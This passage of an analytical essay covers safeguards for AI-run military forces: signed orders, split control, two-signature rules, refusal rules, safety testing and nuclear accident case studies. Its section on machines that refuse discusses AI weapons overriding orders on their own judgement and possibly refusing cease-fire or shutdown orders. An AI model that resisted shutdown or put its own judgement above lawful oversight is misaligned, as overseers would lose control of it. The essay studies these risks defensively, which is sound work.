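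The result changes if the order can succeed without everyone.

| Units the order needs | Success with ten independent commanders | Success with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 9 | 74% | 90% |
| 8 | 93% | 90% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% |

Independent commanders are a good safeguard against an order that needs nearly all of them to comply. When a few refusals make no difference, they are a poor safeguard if most would comply, but they help if most would refuse. For example, if each had a 40% chance of complying, at least six of ten independent commanders would comply 17% of the time, while ten copies of a single commander would comply 40% of the time.

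Human officers are not fully independent of one another, because they share training and hear the same rumours. Copies of a model sometimes disagree, as the simulated crises showed. But if a copy refuses only by chance, it may comply when the commander asks again, whereas an officer who refused on principle will probably refuse again.

### Proving that an order is genuine

Torges takes his safeguards from nuclear forces, which also put overwhelming power in the hands of a few people. One group of safeguards, which he calls *integrity of command*, makes sure the force acts only on genuine orders.

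A *digital signature* can let a drone verify that an order came from headquarters. Headquarters computes the signature from the text of the order and a secret key, and each drone checks it with a matching public key. If anyone has changed a word, the check fails. An enemy who captures a drone finds only the public key, which cannot sign orders. Headquarters could instead share a secret key with its drones, which takes less computing, but anyone who extracted the key from a captured drone could forge orders to every unit that used it.

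A drone must check more than whether an order's signature is valid, because an enemy could record a genuine order to attack a bridge and resend it the next day, when friendly troops are crossing. Each order therefore needs a serial number, an expiry time and a list of the units it applies to. The drone must also check that the signer is entitled to command it.

Exercise orders could also be mistaken for real ones. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* presents a hypothetical command exercise with a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label gets lost, an officer sees three consistent reports of a fictional event, much as in the false alarm of November 1979. The article recommends records of origin that stay attached to the data,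 and permissions that work for one purpose and then expire. Drones could also use different keys for exercises and operations, so a stray exercise order would fail authentication even without its label.

Commanders have good reason to want authentication because it protects their control. The most likely opponents are those who have to pay for it and crews who fear that an expired key will leave their weapons useless. Authentication does not protect against a general who misuses his own key, or against faulty command software that is allowed to sign orders.

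### The cryptographic findings of November 2026

A digital signature protects a weapon only as long as nobody can forge it. A large quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today, so the United States has adopted standards designed to resist one. Its main new signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some problems of this kind.

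The attack does not break ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of the standard. But the group expects the attack to improve, and it does not yet know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

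A less public discovery may matter sooner. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day, a British official confirmed a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A weapon's designer cannot tell from these statements whether the weapon is affected.

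The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for America's most sensitive networks, told their operators to move to quantum-resistant cryptography faster. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that these systems include military command and control and weapons equipment. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* gives the end of 2031 as the deadline for changing signatures on the government's high-value systems. That may be too late, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November that used AI to make a quantum attack on RSA, a widely used older method, more efficient.

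Weapons are harder to fix than websites. A drone bought now may serve for twenty years, and its *hardware root of trust*, the part that checks whether its software is genuine, may be impossible to change. The NSA therefore wants quantum-resistant signatures to be used in that part first. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends choosing the highest security level a system can support, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and making each method easy to replace.

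A drone could, for example, require both an ML-DSA signature and a *hash-based* one, which the lattice attack does not affect, so an enemy would have to forge both. Hash-based signatures are long, which is a drawback on a slow or jammed radio link. Making the checking software easy to replace is also risky, since anyone who can install a new version on a drone can make it accept any order. Software updates therefore need at least as much protection as orders to fire.

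### Limits on how much one node can reach

Even perfect cryptography does not stop someone from stealing a key or breaking into the computer that signs the orders. Torges's second group of safeguards, *containment*, limits the damage when this happens. Each command computer can be given keys only for its own units, so that no single theft gives control of the whole force. A selective nuclear unlock code works the same way. Limits on where and for how long each weapon can operate reduce the damage further.

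Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over each command node and needs to control more than half the force to win. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of that risk comes from a flaw that all the nodes share.

| Equal nodes controlling the force | Nodes the attacker needs | Yearly chance of losing most of the force, no shared flaw | The same, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
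| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Splitting control among three nodes helps a great deal. Going from three to ten helps very little if the nodes share a flaw, because an attacker can exploit it in all of them at once. More nodes also make small losses more common. With ten separate nodes, the chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is nearly 10%, but the force can recover from losing one, which takes away a tenth of its strength.

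Using different AI models reduces the shared risk. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which commanders who rely on the same models lose the variety of thinking that would reveal the models' errors. If five different models each commanded two of the ten units in the earlier example, the chance that all ten would obey the bad order would fall from 90% to 59%. This assumes the models err independently, and models trained on similar data may not.

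Using several different models means testing and maintaining each one separately, and the weakest may be easy for an attacker to compromise. A very capable model might also persuade the others to follow it if they can communicate freely. It would be sensible to cap the share of the force that any one model commands at well below half, and to restrict what the models can send one another.

Torges thinks commanders will accept containment because it protects their control from hackers. They may resist it more than he expects, because it also prevents a lawful commander from directing everything from one place and because a single system is cheaper to buy.

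Davidson (2026) imagines a legal way to remove the limits on how much of a military one person can control in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*. Thousands of officers each control part of an automated American military. An AI system then receives a lawful order to connect all the parts to one terminal, from which anyone, including a thief, could direct the whole force. Neither authentication nor a rule against illegal orders would stop this, because the order is genuine and legal. To make the limits last, a legislature has to write them into law before anyone gives such an order.

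### Checks on the orders themselves

The remaining safeguards, which Torges calls *soundness of command*, deal with genuine orders that should never have been given. One method is to require more than one party to commit the force, as two-person control does in a missile bunker. Machines make this easy to enforce, because a drone can reject any large operation that lacks valid signatures from two people, and no commander can pressure it into accepting just one.

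An insider might divide a large attack into many small orders, so the limit has to apply to the total force committed over, say, a day. The commander should not be able to dismiss the second signer, for the same reasons that a leader at the top should not be able to dismiss the person who gives the second consent.

Torges expects these checks to meet the most resistance because they constrain the commander, who typically has to agree to them. A legislature has more reason to insist on them, since a coup would probably target it.

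The other method is to have the machines refuse certain orders. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe AI systems that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers forbid their systems from assisting coups, both in published descriptions of how the models should behave and in government contracts.

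Davidson tests such rules on an imaginary General Rennick, who commands an automated army corps. Rennick tells the corps's AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the government, and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon and to jam Congress's communications. A rule against helping coups should cover these orders.

In a harder version, Rennick presents a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. The memo is authentic and finds the deployment lawful, but its reasoning looks unsound to the AI. The AI does not know that the head of the office is an associate of Rennick's. If it defers to the memo, it may help to overthrow the government, but if it refuses, it puts its own legal judgement above that of an official body.

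A better rule could require the AI to hold any order to occupy the legislature until a court, or some other body outside the general's control, confirmed it. The AI would then not have to settle the legal question itself. In a real insurrection the delay might lead to deaths, but the government could still send police or human troops in the meantime.

### The danger of machines that refuse

Governments defend military AI by pointing to human control, but a machine that can refuse orders is partly outside that control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'I'm afraid I can't do that'* describes a drone behind enemy lines, out of contact with its operator, that detects women and children near the vehicle it was sent to destroy. To spare them, the drone has to call off the mission on its own.

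The conflict depends on the grounds for refusing an order. Pollard and Grimal consider refusals of both plainly unlawful and immoral orders in *The duty to take precautions in hostilities, and the disobeying of orders*. A law gives a machine a standard that people have written and can change, whereas a general permission to refuse immoral orders would leave much more to whatever values the machine acquired in training.

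American policy leaves some room for the narrower kind of refusal rule. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for military AI to respect the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). A rule that the government itself wrote would fit that aim much better than one a supplier imposed.

A machine that can refuse to fire might also refuse an order to stop. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee, so a government should be slow to trust a model's explanation for refusing. The safest rule lets a machine refuse orders to use force, but never orders to cease fire, return to base or shut down.

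Plotters could order loyal units to stand down before a coup, so an order that disarms the whole force should need two signatures. Local commanders should still be able to stop their own machines at once.

Refusal rules will sometimes block lawful orders. Suppose a force sends a million orders a year and its rule wrongly blocks one lawful order in 10,000. That is 100 mistakes a year, some perhaps in battle. If the rule covers only the use of armed force inside the country, and there are 1,000 such orders a year, the same error rate would mean one mistake every ten years.

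Such a narrow rule would not stop a massacre abroad, but an enemy who learned a broader rule could try to make lawful orders look forbidden. A second officer should be able to release a blocked order after checking it, with a record of who did so.

### A faster enemy

A military that keeps all these checks might lose a war to an enemy that does without them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* argues that the speed and quality of decisions will be decisive. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects that more general AI could push warfare beyond the speed of human thought. The Modern War Institute describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and what an autonomous system does in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

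Most of the checks take little time. A drone can verify a signature in a small fraction of a second. Separate keys cause no delay while commanders use their own units, but they slow the transfer of units between commanders. Only a second signature or a legal check takes minutes or hours, and those apply to large or unusual operations rather than to each shot.

Centralising control can slow an army down. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes Svod, a Russian system meant to speed up decisions at lower levels, where highly centralised command had proved slow. Giving local commanders authority over their own machines can both speed up decisions and limit the damage from a hack. An enemy that puts everything under one node may act quickly, but it can lose everything to one successful hack.

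The objection to requiring two signers is strongest when an enemy attacks the whole force within minutes and cuts off the second signer. The two signers can prepare for this by approving defensive plans in peacetime. A false alarm could also set off these plans, so they should let machines shoot down incoming weapons but not strike back at the country that seems to have launched them.

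## Testing safeguards and finding out that they have weakened

A drone that rejects unsigned orders when it enters service may accept them five years later, after several software updates and a few field repairs. Crews also find shortcuts for dull checks. Armed forces therefore have to establish how well a safeguard works when it is new and keep checking whether it still works that well.

### Numerical standards

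The most exact standards concern accidental nuclear explosions. An early Pentagon study assumed that the American public would accept them about as often as major natural disasters. According to Weaver, the study recommended limiting the yearly probability to 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s several agencies were calculating such probabilities in different ways, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to one year or a weapon's lifetime.

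In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, defined the limits that American designers still use for the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion. The chance must be below 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below 1 in a million in each accident. It must also be below 1 in a million if the weapon's ordinary explosives go off at a single point, as they might in a crash.

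Walske's probability limits apply to malfunctions before anyone has sent the arming signal. For deliberate misuse, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) has a standard in words: nobody may arm or launch a weapon except under war orders or at the direction of competent authority. A probability would mean less here because a rogue officer, unlike a fire, looks for the weakest point in a safeguard.

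Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that governments keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a numerical limit, for instance 1 in 10 million per year, whatever mixture of people and AI runs the command system. The idea comes from American regulators of nuclear power stations, who by 1986 had set a limit of 1 in a million per year of operation for a large release of radioactive material.

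### Why trials cannot prove them

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, the highest value of p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that p is below about 0.3%. Showing that p is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so testers need about 4.7 million trials to show that p is below 1 in a million.

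Real accidents are much too rare to confirm that weapons meet their safety limits. Weaver counts more than 35 accidents and incidents with American nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1960, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Thirty-five accidents without an explosion cannot rule out an 8% chance that an accident causes one, which is 80,000 times the limit of 1 in a million. Even this overstates the evidence, because crews kept the nuclear core of the early weapons separate until shortly before use, so most of these accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Confirming a limit of 1 in 10 million per year on accidental launches would take 30 million years of observation.

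Trials also have to resemble real conditions. When engineers at Sandia National Laboratories began burning and crushing weapon parts, they found that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch and that circuit boards could melt into new connections. A few trials disproved what designers had assumed, which even millions of successful trials could not have proved. The engineers filled a "burned board room" with the results to show visiting officials.

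### What engineers use instead

Engineers can test a weapon's parts separately. Each of the two strong links, the switches that block stray power, needs about 3,000 successful trials, while the whole weapon would need 3 million. But these trials do not show whether one fire could defeat both links. If that happened in 1 accident in 10,000, the risk would be about 100 times the weapon's limit. Engineers therefore rely on computer models that they check against tests, and on physical reasons to expect the parts to fail safely. For example, weak links melt early in a fire.

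*Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of an expert panel's findings, warned that most weapons in the American stockpile would need changes to meet the safety criteria, and that the data for a credible analysis of some of them did not exist. According to Weaver, only half the stockpile had the improved safety design by 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended it.

Saltini and Pan would use an *event tree*, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose that AI software reports an imaginary missile once a year. Automatic cross-checks miss 1% of such errors, officers who look at the source data miss 10% of the rest, and a leader acts on 1% of the false warnings that arrive. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is

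1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

This is 100 times the limit they suggest, so the designers would have to improve the checks or remove the software. But the last two figures are guesses about people. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Even the low end of Barrett and colleagues' range for the risk of nuclear war through a false alarm, 0.02% a year, is 2,000 times the suggested limit. An event tree is a good way to compare two designs, but it gives much weaker evidence that either is safe enough.

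Ordinary trials work well for human checks, which have a lower standard to meet. If a crew catches all 30 of 30 planted errors, it probably misses fewer than 10% of errors. The crew must not know which cases are planted, and the test should cover both busy and quiet hours.

In hostile testing, a skilled team tries to defeat the safeguard. A lock may reject a million random codes and still open for someone who has read the maintenance manual. If the team fails, the designers know only that it found no weakness in the time it had. The testers should not depend on the people whose work they test. Defense Mirror's *DoD Inspector General's Office Evaluates U.S.A.F.'s Nuclear Design Certification* reports that the Air Force met the requirements for certifying three types of aircraft to carry a new nuclear bomb, but that its checks on that work needed more independence.

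For software, engineers can sometimes replace trials with *formal proof*, a mathematical demonstration that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. For example, they could prove that a launcher's program never sends the firing signal without two valid signatures. The proof covers only the rule as written, so if the rule leaves out an expiry time, a program that obeys it will still accept yesterday's order. The proof also depends on the processor working as described. Nobody can prove that software will always recognise an airliner, because there is no exact rule for what an airliner looks like on radar. Formal proof is most useful for a small, simple program that stands between a complicated one and the weapon.

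Complicated AI models still need trials. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of an American intelligence agency argues that the Pentagon should approve a model for a particular task, after statistical tests of that task, rather than for government use in general. This is sensible, since a model that sorts documents well may be bad at sorting targets. The essay goes too far in claiming that the best-performing AI is the safest, because a model can become more accurate on average while its rare errors become harder to notice.

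### The bomber that carried nuclear weapons by mistake

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crews who loaded and flew it thought the missiles had no nuclear warheads.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how this happened. The Air Force was sending cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. Staff at Minot decided to replace one set of six with another whose parts would expire sooner. They changed the movement plan but not the worksheets that crews used every day, so the crews collected the original set, which still had its warheads.

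Four groups should have caught the mistake: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. None of them checked properly. They all believed the missiles were unarmed, which made every check seem pointless. The towing crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

The checks at Minot had been getting weaker for years. Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes checking everything in the storage building before doing any other work, but they had begun to hitch up the trailer at the same time. They had once used orange cones and placards on several sides to mark missiles that had no warheads. By 2007 they used a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the rack. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew to sign for bomber weapons by serial number, though it still required this for the warheads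 of land-based missiles. Some crews did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

Each change saved some effort, and nobody above the base had adequately reviewed them. Inspectors had missed them too. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) reports that 20 of the 21 inspections of Air Force nuclear units after the flight ended in a pass, when inspectors should have been especially strict. A second team, from a Pentagon agency, took part and thought that five of the units should have failed. If it was right, at least four units passed that should have failed.

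The board found several reasons for weak inspections. Inspectors needed no formal qualification, and some were supposed to teach the units they were judging, which could make them too sympathetic. The Air Force's manuals had become vaguer, so inspectors and crews argued about what the rules required. Navy inspectors had to cite a written rule for every fault they reported, which left less to argue about.

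Readiness exercises had shrunk as well, sometimes to preparing a single aircraft. The task force's chairman, General Larry Welch, said they no longer really demonstrated readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that a review three and a half years after the flight recommended fewer inspections.

### The missile that India fired into Pakistan

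On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not fire back. Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* quotes the first official explanation, a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. According to Eastern Mirror, the defence minister told Parliament that the procedures were under review but the missile system was very safe and reliable.

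By August the explanation had changed. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that an inquiry blamed three officers for not following standard procedures, and that the government dismissed them. The air force later told a court that the missiles' combat connectors were still plugged into a junction box on the launcher, although crews should have disconnected them before the convoy moved. Swarajya quotes the inquiry's finding that the combat crew knew the connectors were plugged in and "failed to intervene" to stop the launcher's commander from firing.

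One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, disputes this. He says he was in no position to prevent the launch and alleges gaps and ambiguities in the case against him, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). The government's lawyer told the court that the accident could have led to war, as The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports.

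Even if the inquiry judged the three officers correctly, the designers still have a problem to solve, because a single forgotten step left a missile on a road convoy able to fire. A switch that blocks launching while the vehicle is prepared for travel would have protected Pakistan from the same mistake without relying on a junior officer's willingness to challenge a commander.

### Signs that a safeguard is weakening

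Most of the signs are visible before an accident if someone keeps the right records.

| Sign | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Routine overrides | Crews bypass a lock or alarm on most shifts, not just in emergencies |
| Skipped or merged steps | Crews finish a check faster than anyone could do it |
| Second reviewers who never disagree | The records contain no refusals, although errors are known to occur |
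| Thresholds lowered in a crisis | Nobody has a date for raising them again |
| Rules that people read differently | Several crews, asked separately, describe the same check in different ways |
| Exercises that shrink | The crew practises far fewer tasks than it would have to do in a war |
| Lost reasons | Nobody can explain why a step exists |
| Faults that people find by luck | A long time passes between a fault and its discovery |

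Weaver gives examples of the last two. Designers who worked on a refurbished warhead in the 2000s had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices, because so many experienced people had left after the Cold War. In 2008, a crew went into a Minuteman silo to investigate a sensor reading and found the remains of a fire that had burned five days earlier without anyone noticing.

A reviewer who never refuses a proposal may be unnecessary, or may not be checking them. Suppose that 1% of proposals contain a serious error and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those. In 1,000 proposals the reviewer should refuse about eight, and the chance of no refusals is about 1 in 3,000. If the reviewer has refused none, either the proposals are much better than anyone thought or the reviewer is approving everything. Planting a few bad proposals will show which explanation is right.

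### Can more safeguards make an organisation less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks that adding safeguards can create new dangers. One of his examples in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is a B-52 that crashed near the American air base at Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 with four nuclear weapons on board. The bomber had been circling to watch the base's warning radar, so that if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. If the bomber had crashed into the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, much as it would in a real attack.

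Sagan later described three ways extra safeguards can backfire. The safeguards may share a weakness. People may do less because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. A commander who feels safer may take more risks. For example, if a new lock halves the danger of each flight with live weapons but commanders order three times as many flights, the total danger rises by half.

Adding a second inspector can let more errors through. An inspector who catches 90% of errors alone may become careless when a second joins. If each then catches only 60%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors, compared with 10% for the first inspector alone. The pair does better only if each catches more than about 68%.

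High-reliability theorists such as Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts are more hopeful. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They argue that overlapping checks help in these organisations because people train constantly, watch one another's work and report small mistakes. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing. The theorists claim that good management can make failure very rare, but not that it can prevent failure entirely.

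Both sides can find support in the 2007 flight. Four checks failed together at Minot, as Sagan would expect, but one crew doing its routine work properly at Barksdale found the warheads. The Defense Science Board also thought that the nuclear forces had performed competently for decades before their standards slipped. Sagan responds to such records by arguing that armed forces hide many near misses, sometimes even from themselves. An officer who admits a mistake may lose their career, and a military that only punishes mistakes will hear of fewer of them.

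Sagan's argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to add a check, though it is not a reason to remove checks. A new check should fail in different ways from the existing ones, and someone should measure whether the old checks still catch as much after it is added.

### Fail-safe reviews

A *fail-safe review* examines a country's whole nuclear system for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. Berghofer (2025) notes in *Guarding the unthinkable* that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind, and that it has done so twice.

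Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led the first committee, from 1990 to 1992. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes what is public about it. The committee asked whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a proper order in time. It heard from outside experts, used hostile testing and recorded dissenting views. It considered coded locks for weapons at sea and devices that could destroy a missile after launch. Such a device could stop a missile launched by mistake, but an enemy who learned the signal that triggers it could also stop a justified launch.

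*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that the review led to more than 50 steps. Outsiders can trace very few of them. There is good evidence that the Navy fitted the coded locks, finishing in 1996 or 1997, but hardly any public information on what happened to the destruct devices.

Congress ordered the second review in a law for 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, it covered the weapons, the command system and the warning sensors. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. NTI is more likely to know, because it had worked with Congress to get the review. Neither account gives any findings.

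Much of this secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But a government could publish how many recommendations it received and how many it has carried out. France shows that some openness is possible. Its defence code sets out who is responsible for nuclear security and keeps that chain of responsibility separate from the one for carrying out a strike. Britain has a group that monitors weaknesses in its deterrent, but reveals little about the group's work.

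APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* records that 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states in February 2026 to strengthen their safeguards. In September, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) called for reviews that also cover AI, including its use in intelligence, targeting and advice outside the command system. NTI warns that AI may undermine three assumptions that earlier reviewers could make: that systems mostly behave as designed, that people make the important judgements, and that tests can show whether a technology works.

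A country can review its own system without a treaty or foreign inspectors, so this is one of the easier proposals to carry out. But thirty years passed between the two American reviews, and a command centre may replace an AI model within months. A substantial change to the software should therefore trigger a new review of the parts it affects.

### A worked review of one air-defence battery

In an invented example, a missile battery protects an airfield near a border. Its headquarters must approve every shot in peacetime, but the battery may fire without approval in a crisis. Over six months, all 600 aircraft that its software marked as hostile were harmless. Reviewers compare the rules with the battery's records and test each step.

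| Step | The rule | What the reviewers find | The change they make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The software needs strong evidence to mark an aircraft as hostile | The crew lowered the threshold during a border scare and never restored it, and alerts rose from 20 to 100 a month | A lowered threshold expires after three days unless headquarters renews it |
| Assessment | The operator compares the track with a second radar, which takes at least 15 seconds | Operators took under 5 seconds in 480 of 600 cases, and one program processes both radars' data | The screen shows the second radar's unprocessed data before the operator can decide |
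| Decision | The duty officer judges the track separately | The officer agreed with the operator every time | The officer sees the track before hearing the operator's opinion |
| Order | The launcher accepts only authenticated orders | It rejected 50 forged orders but accepted a genuine one that testers had recorded the day before | Orders carry serial numbers and expiry times |
| Unlocking | Launchers stay on standby until the officer needs them | Crews left them ready to fire on 140 of 180 days, because starting them takes 40 seconds | Engineers shorten the start-up, and headquarters sees when a launcher is ready |
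| Firing | The officer can stop a launch | The stop signal takes 4 seconds, but the missile leaves after 2 | The launcher waits 5 seconds if the target could be an aircraft |

The battery has never shot at the wrong aircraft, as its commander points out, because headquarters refused the mistaken requests. Of 600 false alerts, the operators dismissed 510 and passed on 90, and the duty officer agreed with all 90. Since the officer caught none of these 90 mistakes, the officer probably stops fewer than about 3% of the operators' mistakes. In a crisis, when headquarters no longer has to approve, 15% of false alerts could lead to shots. At 100 false alerts a month, that would be 15 wrongful shots a month.

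The reviewers also have to protect the "always" half of the requirement, so they mix 60 simulated attacks with 60 harmless aircraft that the software has marked as hostile, and run the test before and after the changes. After the changes, the crew fires at one harmless aircraft instead of nine, but misses five attacks instead of three. The two extra misses could easily be due to chance, but slower checks probably do make the crew miss some attacks.

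One wrongful shot in 60 is much better than nine, but the true rate could still be as high as 8%. With the threshold restored and 20 alerts a month, the measured rate would mean a wrongful shot about every three months of a crisis, which is too often for a battery near airliners. The reviewers let the battery fire on its own only at targets that fly too low and too fast to be airliners. They still require headquarters' approval for everything else, even in a crisis.

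The commander asks what it would take to lift that restriction. The battery's crews would have to handle about 720 planted alerts without a mistake to show that it would make fewer than one wrongful shot in a year of 240 alerts. They would have to start again whenever the software changed.
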